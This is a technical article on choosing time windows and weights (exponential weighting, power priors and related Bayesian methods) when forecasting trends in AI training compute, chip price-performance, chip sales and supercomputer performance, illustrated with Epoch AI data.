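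Forecasters rarely know the date or size of a break. In simulations, Pesaran and Timmermann found that estimating the date helped most when the break was large. For small breaks, averaging forecasts over windows of different lengths worked better than estimating a date. That average also gives older observations less weight, since they appear in fewer windows.

Pesaran and colleagues reached a similar result by averaging their two-level weights over all possible break dates. The resulting weights rise steadily towards the present and put more emphasis on the newest observations than exponential weights usually do. In forecasts of economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009, they improved on equal weights more than the other methods tested did. Methods that relied on an estimated break date did poorly. National economies differ from AI compute in many ways, but breaks in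 AI compute trends are also hard to date, and the date of the 2018 slowdown among frontier models is uncertain by years.

When a trend has several breaks, the best weights may not fall with age. If growth was slower than it is now in the oldest era and faster in the middle one, giving the oldest data more weight can cancel some of the error from the middle era. Compute growth since 1952 has roughly this pattern. But calculating these weights requires accurate estimates of every break, so relying on them for a forecast would be risky.

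### More models in recent years

A fit that counts every AI model equally already gives more weight to recent years, because they contain more models. The number of notable models with compute estimates in Epoch AI's table rises from 5 for 2010 to 64 for 2023, doubling about every 3.5 years. Each year's total weight therefore falls going back in time, much as it would with a 3.5-year half-life and evenly spaced data. Adding a three-year half-life makes each year's total weight halve about every 1.6 years.

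The pattern changes in the latest data, which have 54 models from 2024 and only 22 from 2025. With a three-year half-life measured from 2025, the 2023 models have a total weight of 40, the 2024 models 43 and the 2025 models 22. A forecaster who used this weighting to emphasise the newest year would therefore give 2025 about half as much influence as 2024.

Adding up the weights by year before fitting shows when a year has a large total because it has many models, not only because it is recent. Dividing each model's weight by the number of models from its year would make the yearly totals depend only on age. But it would also make each of the five models from 2010 count 13 times as much as a model from 2023, before the age discount, and lose much of the precision that the larger recent samples provide.

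Age should also mean time since release, not a model's position in the list. A half-life of 30 models would cover six years at the 2010 rate of release but less than six months at the 2023 rate. Gardner describes Wright's method of basing the weights on dates when a series has gaps or irregular intervals. The effective sample size can also overstate the evidence, because it counts several versions of the same model as separate observations.

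### Uncertain estimates for the newest models

Exponential weights give the newest data the most influence, but developers often disclose the least about their newest models. If the 2024 estimate in the example above were ten times too high, the error would raise estimated growth from 5.4-fold to 5.8-fold a year with equal weights, from 4.9-fold to 5.8-fold with a three-year half-life, and from 4.3-fold to 7.7-fold with a one-year half-life.

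A forecaster can allow for age and uncertainty together:

w = 2^(−age / h) / (s² + u²)

Here s is the real scatter of models around the trend, and u is the standard error of the compute estimate, both in orders of magnitude. The ranges for Epoch AI's best and worst confidence grades imply values of u of about 0.29 and 0.91. If s is 0.7, a model with the worst grade should have 44 per cent of the weight of an equally old model with the best grade. With a three-year half-life, being 3.6 years older reduces a model's weight by the same proportion.

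Leaving out s would cut the weight to 10 per cent, which is too severe, because even a model whose compute is known exactly can lie far from the trend. A precise compute figure therefore adds less information about growth than the confidence grades alone would suggest.

These weights reduce the effect of random errors, but they don't remove a bias that most recent estimates share, such as one caused by assuming too low a utilisation rate. They also don't correct for missing models. If the largest recent systems have no compute estimates, a short half-life puts most of the weight on the years when the most important models are missing from the data.

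## Using an earlier era as a power prior

Exponential weights discount each model according to its age. A forecaster who can date a change in conditions may prefer to discount all earlier data by the same amount. In Bayesian statistics, a power prior does this. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before seeing new data, and uses those data to update it to a posterior, the distribution afterwards. A power prior is a prior made from older data at reduced weight.

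The method comes from medical research. Ibrahim and Chen developed it in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (2000) for cases such as a clinical trial that follows an earlier trial of a similar treatment, or a cancer study in mice that can use records of untreated mice from past experiments. *The power prior* (Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports that researchers have since used it in engineering and economics too.

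### The formula

The posterior is:

posterior(θ) ∝ L(θ | new data) × L(θ | old data)^a × initial prior(θ)

Here θ stands for the unknown quantities, such as the slope and level of a trend, ∝ means "proportional to", and L is again the likelihood. The initial prior is usually almost flat, so it has little effect. The power a (not the intercept of a trend line) lies between 0 and 1. With a = 0, the old likelihood becomes 1 and the old data drop out. With a = 1, the old data count in full, as if the analyst had pooled them with the new data. With a = 0.5, two old observations carry as much information as one would at full weight.

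For a growth rate, the formula reduces to a weighted average. Suppose the old era has a fitted slope of b₀ with standard error s₀, and the new era has b₁ with standard error s₁. If the errors are normal and each era has its own level, the old data's likelihood for a slope b is a bell curve:

L(b | old data) ∝ exp[−(b − b₀)² / (2s₀²)]

Raising this to the power a multiplies the exponent by a, which has the same effect as replacing the variance s₀² with s₀²/a. Multiplying by the new likelihood adds the two exponents, and completing the square gives another bell curve:

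mean = (b₁/s₁² + a × b₀/s₀²) ÷ (1/s₁² + a/s₀²)

variance = 1 ÷ (1/s₁² + a/s₀²)

Precision is the reciprocal of variance, so the mean is a precision-weighted average in which the old precision is multiplied by *a*. In *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, Chen and Ibrahim (2006) derive the same result for simple averages and a matching one for regressions.

Exponential weighting is a power prior with a different power for every AI model. Ibrahim and Chen let each old study have its own power, and an analyst can treat each AI model as a study. With normal errors, raising one model's likelihood to the power w multiplies its squared distance from the line by w. With a flat initial prior, the most probable line is then the weighted least squares line. Powers that halve each time a model's age increases by a fixed amount reproduce exponential weights, while a single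 power for all older models gives the two-level weights that Pesaran and colleagues recommended for one known break. A forecaster with three or four eras could give each its own power, an option in the R package *hdbayes* (2025).

### An example with two eras

The data of Sevilla and colleagues can be split into two eras at December 2017, with doubling times of 3.7 months (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 6.2) before and 4.5 months (3.3 to 7.1) after. In orders of magnitude per year, the slope is 0.98 for the old era and 0.80 for the new one. Dividing the width of each converted interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of 0.18 and 0.15. The table shows the results of combining the two slopes with different powers.

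| Power a | Slope (OOM a year) | Doubling time in months (95% range) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 10,000-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 4.4 (3.3 to 6.5) | 14,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 4.3 (3.3 to 6.1) | 17,000-fold |
| 1 | 0.87 | 4.1 (3.3 to 5.6) | 23,000-fold |

Raising the power from no borrowing to full borrowing shortens the doubling time by less than half a month, but that more than doubles the five-year projection. Including the old era mostly rules out slow growth, since the fast end of the doubling-time range stays at 3.3 months.

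The ranges narrow as the power a rises, but this isn't evidence that the eras should be combined. The variance formula doesn't contain the difference between the two slopes, so the standard error would shrink just as much if the old slope had been zero. An analyst who picked the power with the narrowest range would always choose a = 1.

Dividing the data just after the AlphaGo peak also tends to make both slopes steeper, so they are less independent than the calculation assumes. A power prior would treat the agreement this produces as real evidence for fast growth.

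### Sharing a slope, a level or both

Fitting one line through all the models from both periods gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than any in the table. The 4.1-month estimate, with a = 1, also uses every model at full weight, but it comes from a fit in which the eras share a slope and the level can fall between them. The single line makes no allowance for the twentyfold drop in level.

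The difference is large even when the power is small. The table below assumes evenly spaced models and equal scatter in both eras, so its last figure is 5.3 months rather than the published 5.7.

| Power a | Slope shared (months) | Slope and level shared (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

Data from the old era shifts the estimated doubling time in one direction if the two eras share only a slope, and in the opposite direction if they share the whole line, both slope and intercept. Sharing the whole line at a tenth of full weight moves the doubling time about as far as sharing only the slope at full weight.

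The eras could also share only a level, so that the two lines meet at the end of 2017 but can have different slopes. This is the change-of-slope model from the search for breaks, and on the same assumptions it gives a doubling time of about 5.6 months for the later era. Most of the move from 4.5 towards 5.7 months therefore comes from sharing the level.

Before choosing a power, the forecaster has to decide what carried over from the earlier era. If the drop reflects a lasting change in which models the database lists, the old level is misleading and only the slope should carry over. If the drop is mostly an effect of cutting the series just after a peak, separating the levels discards good information about how much compute grew between the two periods. The second explanation fits this case better. Over five years, a doubling time of 5.7 months gives growth of about 1,500-fold, compared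 with 23,000-fold for 4.1 months, so this decision matters far more than the choice between a = 0 and a = 1.

### Setting the power by judgment

The simplest approach is to fix a at several values and report the result for each, as in the tables above. Ibrahim and Chen advise trying both small and large weights and warn against relying on one setting.

A more structured way is to ask how far growth rates tend to differ between eras. Chen and Ibrahim compare the power prior with a hierarchical model, in which each era has its own true slope and these slopes vary around a common average. If τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes, the two methods give the same answer for the new slope when:

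a = s₀² / (s₀² + 2τ²)

For the example above, a τ of 0.1 OOM a year gives a power of 0.62, and a τ of 0.2 gives 0.29. Few people have an intuition for what a power of 0.62 means, but a forecaster can judge whether growth rates in different eras usually differ by 0.1 or 0.5 OOM a year.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, asks which fixed power would give the best probability forecasts of new data. The answer is:

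a = d / (2 × N₀ × D₀ + d)

Here d is the number of unknown quantities, N₀ is the number of old observations, and D₀ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the new trend describes an old observation. For a single slope with normal errors, the power becomes s₀² / (s₀² + Δ²), where Δ is the true difference between the eras' slopes. This agrees with the hierarchical formula because the squared difference between two slopes with standard deviation τ averages 2τ². This power also minimises the expected squared error of the combined slope.

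The true difference, Δ, is unknown. In the example, the observed difference is 0.17 OOM a year, which would give a power of 0.52. But its standard error is 0.23, so Δ could be zero, which calls for full pooling, or over 0.6, which calls for a power below 0.1. Reznik argues that a rough estimate of Δ is enough, because using twice the ideal power reduces predictive accuracy only slightly.

Precise old data need a much lower power if they come from a different trend. The 19 models from 1952 to 2009 have a slope of 0.17 with a standard error of only 0.027, because they cover 58 years. The slope from 2010 to 2022 is 0.65, with a standard error of 0.036. Fully pooling the slopes would give a doubling time of 10.4 months. Even a power of 0.1 gives 6.3 months, just outside the newer era's own interval of 5.0 to 6.2. Reznik's formula, with the observed difference in place of the true one, gives a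 power of 0.003 and leaves the doubling time at 5.6 months.

Reznik also proves that discounting all the old data predicts better than keeping a smaller part of them at full weight. The proof assumes that the smaller part comes from the same design as the whole, but dropping the earliest years changes the dates in the fit. The result therefore doesn't settle whether a forecaster should use a power prior or a hard cut-off.

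### Choosing the power by predictive fit

Another option is to fit the trend with several powers and keep the one that best predicts data left out of the fit. *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions* compares powers in a similar way in a study of perception, using predictive density and squared error.

When the power is chosen by cross-validation for AI compute, the left-out models should all come from the new era. If some come from the old era, a high power scores better because it helps the fit describe the past. Even when only new models are left out, cross-validation is a weak guide to forecasts beyond the last date in the data, where the old era has the most influence.

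### Estimating the power from the data

A Bayesian can also treat a as unknown, give it a prior of its own and let the data update it. Ibrahim and Chen proposed this in their original paper, with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Their version multiplied the old likelihood raised to the power a by the prior for a. It left out a normalising constant:

C(a) = ∫ L(θ | old data)^a × initial prior(θ) dθ

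Dividing by C(a) makes the prior for θ integrate to one at every value of a. When a is fixed, C(a) is a constant and cancels out of the posterior. When a is unknown, omitting C(a) changes the posterior, because the likelihood contains arbitrary constant factors that no longer cancel once they are raised to the power a.

For example, suppose 31 old models scatter around their compute trend by one OOM. Their joint likelihood peaks at roughly 10⁻¹⁹. The version without the constant includes this number raised to the power a, so it strongly favours a power near 0 even if the eras have identical slopes. If we instead measure log compute in units of ten OOM, each model's probability density becomes ten times as high, the peak likelihood rises to about 10¹², and the same data favour a power near 1.

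Duan, Ye and Smith proposed dividing by C(a), which gives the normalised power prior. Arbitrary constants in the likelihood then cancel, as *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) explains. *A note on the power prior* (Branson, Spiegelhalter and Neuenschwander, 2009) showed that the standard way of estimating the power was inappropriate and recommended a modified version or a different method.

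The missing constant probably affected one of Ibrahim and Chen's examples. They analysed an AIDS trial with 183 patients and used an earlier trial with 823 patients as the old data. A prior for the power a, centred on 0.5, led to an average estimate of only 0.02, and one centred on 0.99 led to 0.53. The likelihood of 823 yes-or-no outcomes is a tiny number, so the formula would have pushed the power down whether or not the trials agreed. The choice of prior also affected the medical result, since the 95 per cent interval for the treatment effect excluded zero only with the prior that most favoured borrowing.

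C(a) can be hard to calculate for complicated models. Chen and Lu (2026) say in *On the Computation of Normalized Power Priors* that this has held back routine use of these priors, and they propose approximating C(a) with standard Bayesian software. For a straight-line trend with known scatter and a flat initial prior, C(a) has a simple formula, so a compute forecaster can avoid most of the difficulty.

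### Why two eras cannot settle the power

Normalising the prior doesn't make the data informative about a. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) derives the posterior for a when each data set supplies one estimate and its standard error. With a flat prior for a, the posterior is proportional to the normal density of the difference b₁ − b₀, with variance s₁² + s₀²/a.

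Applying this to the two compute slopes gives an average power of 0.56, compared with a prior average of 0.50. The 95 per cent range for the power is 0.07 to 0.98. If the two slopes had matched exactly, the average would have been 0.58. The estimated doubling time, averaged over these powers, is about 4.3 months, almost the same as with a fixed power of 0.5.

More models would not help much if the eras agree. Pawel and colleagues prove that the power never converges to 1, even when both data sets are huge and match perfectly. With a flat prior, the best possible result is a distribution for the power with an average of 0.6. This is because the power describes how much data sets differ, and a forecaster with two eras has only one difference to learn from, however many models each era contains.

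Disagreement is easier to detect. For the slopes before and after 2010, the same calculation gives an average power of about 0.01, but those slopes differ by 17 times the old slope's standard error. Pawel and colleagues note that with a difference of three standard errors, the posterior has only a slight peak, at about 0.1, even if the new data are perfectly precise.

They suggest fixing the power a, giving it a prior that favours high values, or choosing it by empirical Bayes, which takes the value that makes the new data most probable. Empirical Bayes does allow full pooling. For a single slope, it picks a = 1 whenever the two estimates differ by less than the standard error of their difference, as they do in the 2012 to 2022 example. The forecaster then treats a as known, so the result looks more certain than the evidence justifies.

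### Priors that borrow less when eras conflict

A fixed power gives the earlier era the same weight whether or not it conflicts with the later one. With a = 0.5, the pre-2010 slope would raise the estimated doubling time for the later era from 5.6 to 8.5 months, although the two eras plainly differ. Two alternatives from clinical trials automatically borrow less when the eras conflict.

A commensurate prior gives the new era its own slope and centres the prior for it on the old slope. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* describes this method for response rates in trials, with a parameter that controls how closely the new rate should follow the old one. For a growth rate, if the extra variance between eras is fixed at v, the old estimate enters with a variance of s₀² + v, which is the same as a power prior with a = s₀² / (s₀² + v). When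 v is unknown, a large gap between the slopes makes a large v more likely, which reduces the old era's influence. With only two eras, though, the data provide little information about v, as with a, so the result depends heavily on the prior for v.

A robust mixture prior combines an informative prior based on the old data with a vague one:

prior = w × informative prior + (1 − w) × vague prior

The weight w is the forecaster's initial probability that the old data apply. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes a version by Schmidli and colleagues in which the weight on the vague part is the probability of conflict. The new data update both the slope and w, and w falls if those data would be surprising under the informative prior.

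With w = 0.5 and a vague prior centred on the old slope (standard deviation of one OOM a year), the weight on the old data rises to 0.77 for the eras on either side of December 2017, and the doubling time is 4.2 months. For the eras on either side of 2010, the weight falls almost to zero and the doubling time stays at 5.6 months. The same settings give sensible results in both cases.

Widening the vague prior increases borrowing from the old data, which few people would expect. If its standard deviation were ten OOM a year, the weight on the old data in the first case would rise to 0.97, because such a wide distribution gives very little probability to any particular slope. A standard deviation of about one is more reasonable for compute, since ten would make billionfold annual growth quite plausible.

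In clinical trials, statisticians often set the weight by simulation. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* says they may choose it to limit how often an ineffective treatment appears to work. A compute forecaster could similarly simulate eras with equal and unequal slopes and check how far the estimate under each prior falls from the current rate. The same paper extends mixture priors to several quantities at once, which would let a forecaster borrow both the slope and the level of a trend line. If only one of them carried over, the two would need separate treatment.

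### The closest method in AI forecasting

No published forecast of AI compute appears to use a power prior. The closest is Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022), which combines growth rates from before and after 2010 as a weighted geometric mean. All the weight is on the recent rate at first, and it shifts towards the older rate as the projection approaches a "reversion date", when growth is due to slow towards the pace of Moore's law. The scenarios put that date 8, 12 or 18 years after 2022, with probabilities of 75, 20 and 5 per cent based on judgment.

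These weights describe how growth might change in the future, whereas a power prior uses old data to estimate current growth. According to the text, the weight on the recent rate is one half on the reversion date, but the formula gives 0.61. With doubling times of 6 and 20 months, compute would then double every 9.6 months on that date instead of every 11.

Another step in the same projection is closer to using an informative prior. Epoch AI thought its pre-2010 growth rate estimate was too uncertain, given how well established Moore's law is, so it averaged the estimate with the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time. It chose equal weights by judgment, much as an analyst might set the power in a power prior by hand.

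## Choosing the period for chip price, performance and supply trends

Training compute grows because developers use more chips, run them for longer and get more computing power for each dollar. Forecasts often need growth rates for hardware as well as for models, and a period that suits one may not suit the other. Dozens of notable models come out in a typical year, but NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, releases a new main generation of data-centre chips only every two or three years: Volta in 2017, Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. A short window may fall entirely within one generation, or cover little more than the switch between two.

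### Generations, lags and number formats

Buyers take time to switch to a new chip. NVIDIA first shipped the H100, the main Hopper chip, in late 2022, according to Epoch AI. The H100 and the similar H200 accounted for more than half of spending on AI chips from the second quarter of 2023. Hopper chips didn't supply more than half of NVIDIA's installed computing power until the second quarter of 2024. One new product therefore affects launch, sales and installed-capacity data at different times, spread over about 18 months, so a break date found in one series won't necessarily suit the others.

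Number formats also change. A chip can calculate with numbers of 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the 16-bit speed of each year's best NVIDIA GPU grew 69 per cent a year from 2007 to 2025. Part of that growth was a one-off gain. NVIDIA added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and units for multiplying matrices, called Tensor Cores, in 2017, which together made 16-bit calculations about ten times as fast.

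A jump in level steepens a fitted line, and the formula given earlier for a drop also gives the size of this effect. A tenfold jump a little over halfway through an 18-year window adds about 0.08 OOM a year to the slope. Without the jump, the fitted growth rate would be about 40 per cent a year instead of 69 per cent. A forecaster who expects no further gain of that kind should use the lower rate.

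Switching number formats partway through a series inflates growth even more. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described a 25-fold improvement every five years, known as Huang's law. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such estimates compare 16-bit speeds on older chips with speeds for formats as short as 4 bits on newer ones. This nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and chip designers can't keep shortening the formats for long.

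### Price-performance from 2023 to 2025

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The series covers 24 chips. Epoch AI measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format, so doubling the speed by halving the bits doesn't change the score. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, price-performance grew 49 per cent a year (with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66), which means it doubled every 1.7 years.

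Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 per cent a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Epoch AI publishes the spending and performance per dollar for each group of chips, so readers can rebuild the series and fit other periods.

| Quarters in the fit | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2025 | 49% | 1.7 | 7.4-fold |
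| Q3 2023 to Q4 2025 | 65% | 1.4 | 12-fold |
| Q1 2024 to Q4 2025 | 83% | 1.1 | 20-fold |
| Q3 2024 to Q4 2025 | 97% | 1.0 | 30-fold |
| Q1 2025 to Q4 2025 | 66% | 1.4 | 12-fold |
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2024 | 19% | 4.0 | 2.4-fold |
| Q1 2023 to Q2 2024 | 7% | 10 | 1.4-fold |

Moving the start from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2024 doubles the growth rate and quadruples the five-year projection. Each later start drops more of the flat Hopper period but keeps the whole rise that followed. A forecaster at the end of 2024 would instead have underestimated growth, because the series contained most of the flat period and only the first quarter of Blackwell sales. The published interval excludes both 19 and 97 per cent, because the bootstrap resamples quarters from the same three years.

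Epoch AI's price data probably exaggerate the steps in price-performance. Most chips in the data have a single price for as long as they sell, so the average changes mainly when buyers switch from one chip to another. Only the H100 and H200 get cheaper, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. If sellers also discounted other ageing chips, true price-performance rose more smoothly.

A better window starts and ends at the same stage of the product cycle. Blackwell's share of spending in each quarter of 2025 was close to that of the H100 and H200 two years earlier, so it is natural to compare each quarter of 2025 with the same quarter of 2023.

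| Quarters compared | H100 and H200 share in 2023 | Blackwell share in 2025 | Price-performance growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 48% | 47% | 32% |
| Q2 | 63% | 60% | 51% |
| Q3 | 70% | 72% | 62% |
| Q4 | 86% | 79% | 61% |

The average is 51 per cent a year, close to the 49 per cent from the full fit. The three-year window gives a sensible result because it runs from the spread of one generation to the spread of the next. But it contains only one full change of generation, so it is weak evidence of whether the next generation will bring a similar gain.

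### Separating the period from the metric

Most longer-run estimates of price-performance growth are below 49 per cent, but much of the difference comes from how Epoch AI scores one chip, NVIDIA's GB300, rather than from faster progress. In Epoch AI's sales data, the B200 and B300, the GPUs used in the GB200 and GB300, have the same 8-bit speed, about 2.5 times that of an H100. The B300 costs $43,000 and the B200 $37,000, so the B300 is worse value at 8 bits. Yet in the price-performance series, the GB300 delivers about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200.

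The likely explanation is 4-bit arithmetic. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the B300 is about 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Multiplying speed by bits gives it a score about one and a half times as high at 4 bits as at 8. Scoring the GB300 at 8 bits, with every other chip unchanged, lowers annual growth for 2023 to 2025 from 49 to 40 per cent. In the fit that starts in the third quarter of 2024, it lowers annual growth from 97 to 63 per cent. Whether the higher figures are right depends on how much AI work can use 4-bit numbers.

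Combining two of Del Sozzo and colleagues' growth rates gives the longest series for AI-relevant chips. The best GPU's 16-bit speed rose 68.7 per cent a year and its launch price rose 22.7 per cent, so speed per dollar rose 37 per cent a year (1.687/1.227 = 1.37). Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It also includes estimates from earlier research, including the economist William Nordhaus's 2001 study of the long history of computing.

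| Series | Period | Measure of speed | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips sold | 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | 49% | 1.7 |
| The same, with the GB300 at 8 bits | 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | 40% | 2.1 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, best NVIDIA GPU each year | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 37% | 2.2 |
| The same GPUs | 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 29% | 2.8 |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 40% | 2.1 |
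| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 |
| Nordhaus, CPU-based | Up to 2001 | Instructions per second | 54% | 1.6 |

Growth rates depend on the metric, even when the chips and dates stay the same. For the best NVIDIA GPUs, speed per dollar grew 37 per cent a year at 16 bits and 29 per cent at 32 bits, but memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 5.6 per cent. A forecaster studying work that depends heavily on memory bandwidth would need the last rate.

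Changing the period makes little difference once the metrics are more alike. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who don't adjust prices for inflation, find a rate of 37 per cent over 18 years. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's rate for 2023 to 2025 is 45 per cent, or about 36 per cent with the GB300 at 8 bits. The close match between 36 and 37 per cent is partly luck, because one series follows average spending across several makers and the other follows a single top NVIDIA chip each year. Still, it gives little reason to think that price-performance has recently accelerated.

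Differences in which chips are included or how prices are measured can be mistaken for effects of the period. The doubling time for machine-learning GPUs has a wide 95 per cent interval, 1.5 to 3.1years, and Epoch AI suspects that it is shorter than the figure for all GPUs because researchers bought better chips over time. For the underlying hardware trend, it prefers the all-GPU estimate of 2.5 years. Epoch AI's series for leading GPUs adds a share of the server's cost to each chip's price and adjusts for inflation with a producer price index, whereas its sales series excludes server costs and uses consumer prices.

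Nordhaus's faster rate comes from an older period and a different measure. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that doubling times were 1.7 years for instructions per second and 2.3 years for floating-point operations on CPUs, so the choice of measure could explain much of the gap between Nordhaus's rate and those in later GPU studies. There is also some evidence of a real slowdown. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines described Moore's law, with a doubling time of one to two years, as a reasonable fit until the mid-2000s, and put the doubling time at three to four years from about 2008 to 2018.

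Hobbhahn and Besiroglu start in 2006 because GPUs before about that time could not do general-purpose computing, and most of their data sheets gave no FLOP/s figure. This reasoning is a good model for choosing a hardware era. Weighting could not have made the earlier data comparable with the later data, because they covered different products and the measurements were uncertain.

### Installed stock and new sales

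Supply forecasts can track the total computing power in operation (a stock) or the computing power sold each quarter (a flow). The two can grow at different rates for years, and headline writers often confuse them.

| Quantity | Period | Growth a year | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA computing power in operation | 2019–2024 | 2.3-fold (2.2 to 2.5) | Stock |
| AI chips sold, January 2026 estimate | 2022–2025 | 3.3-fold (2.7 to 4.1) | Flow |
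| AI chips sold, October 2026 estimate | 2023 | About 6-fold | Flow |
| AI chips sold, October 2026 estimate | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | Flow |

All four estimates come from Epoch AI. The January estimate's headline is about total available capacity, but Epoch AI fitted the trend to quarterly sales. It measures those sales in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same 8-bit speed.

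If few chips retire, the stock grows each year by a factor of:

1 + (computing power added this year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

A stock can therefore keep growing quickly after sales stop rising. If a stock of 1 unit gains 2 units in a year, it triples. If it gains another 2 units the next year, it still grows by two-thirds, although sales haven't grown.

Because a stock adds up many years of sales, its growth rate is less sensitive to the start date. In Epoch AI's data for NVIDIA, installed computing power grew 2.4-fold a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, 2.3-fold from the end of 2021, and 2.1-fold from the end of 2022. The rate stays at 2.3-fold if chips last three or nine years on average instead of five, and it changes by no more than a tenth if the delay between sale and first use is one or six months instead of three. The disadvantage is that a change in sales shows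 up in the stock only gradually.

### What a one-year surge does to each window

In 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold. Epoch AI now treats that year separately from the period since 2024. To show why this matters, the example below uses hypothetical sales that grow steadily at 2.5-fold a year except in 2023, when they grow sixfold, with a log-linear trend fitted to each window.

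| Window | Fitted growth in sales a year |
|---|---|
| 2023 only | 6.0-fold |
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.9-fold |
| 2022 to 2025 | 3.4-fold |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 3.0-fold |
| 2019 to mid-2026 | 3.0-fold |
| 2024 to mid-2026 | 2.5-fold |

The surge alone can account for the difference between the January and October estimates. It strongly affects a fit to 2022–2025 because it falls near the middle of that window, where growth has the most influence on the slope. Starting in 2023 puts the surge at the edge and reduces its weight, but removing it requires starting in 2024 or modeling it as a separate period. Over five years, quarterly sales would grow about 390-fold at a rate of 3.3-fold a year, compared with 98-fold at 2.5-fold a year.

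The same surge affects the stock for much longer. If sales had grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time before 2023, the stock would grow as follows:

| Year | Growth in sales | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 2023 | 6.0-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 2024 | 2.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 2025 | 2.5-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 2026 | 2.5-fold | 2.6-fold |

In the example, the stock is still growing faster than sales three years after the surge. A forecaster estimating future capacity should project sales, add them to the existing stock and subtract retired chips, instead of extending the stock's recent growth rate.

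The January estimate was also probably fitted to incomplete data. Epoch AI's table marks the NVIDIA and Google figures for the last quarter of 2025 as incomplete, and the total for that quarter is 60 per cent below the one before. A refit that includes that quarter gives growth of 3.4-fold a year, close to the published 3.3-fold, while a refit without it gives about 3.9-fold.

The other problem works in the opposite direction. Data for makers other than NVIDIA and Google begin only in 2024. In Epoch AI's table, these makers supply a quarter of the computing power sold in Q1 2024, so their entry alone raises the total by a third. Yet Epoch AI says that they had less than a tenth of production at that point and that leaving out their earlier sales hardly affects the trend. With only NVIDIA and Google, and without the incomplete quarter, growth is about 3.5-fold a year. The two errors nearly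 cancel in the published figure but might not over a different period.

Epoch AI finds some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a gap between product generations. NVIDIA had started shipping Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, but had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Quarterly figures can also change sharply. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. A forecaster who refits the trend before Rubin sales appear in the data will probably underestimate growth, much as someone fitting the price-performance trend just before Blackwell would have.

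Here too, the choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of dates. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. The agent measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which the 8-bit measure leaves out because it counts only peak operations.

### Supercomputers and the largest data centre

The start date matters especially in series that track the largest machines, because a few projects can set the starting level. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit speed when they began operating. From 2019 to early 2025, their performance grew 2.5-fold a year (2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year. The period covers three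 generations of NVIDIA chips, so this trend depends less on a single product launch than the price-performance trend does.

The team began its trend in 2019 because its systematic data collection starts then. It found several large systems from 2017 and 2018 that lie well above the later trend, but could not tell whether these remained the largest until 2021 or whether the data were missing others. Summit, a US government machine, was the fastest system in 2019. The leader in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, was a little over 50 times as fast, an increase of only 1.9-fold a year, because Summit was so far ahead of most of the top ten in 2019.

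Pilz and colleagues expect that including the older systems would lower the growth rate for chip numbers. They treat those systems with caution because the systems mainly served scientific research rather than large AI training runs. Performance grew faster among leading company systems (2.7-fold a year) than among public ones (1.9-fold). The post-2019 company series is therefore more relevant to a forecast of company training clusters than a longer series that begins with government laboratories, though the doubt about missing early systems remains.

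The record for a single data centre has a much shorter usable history. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing 3.3-fold a year. Its data go back to 2019 but probably include the largest sites only from 2024. Epoch chose August 2024 as the starting point because xAI launched Colossus 1 then and the investment boom that followed ChatGPT was starting to produce finished data centres.

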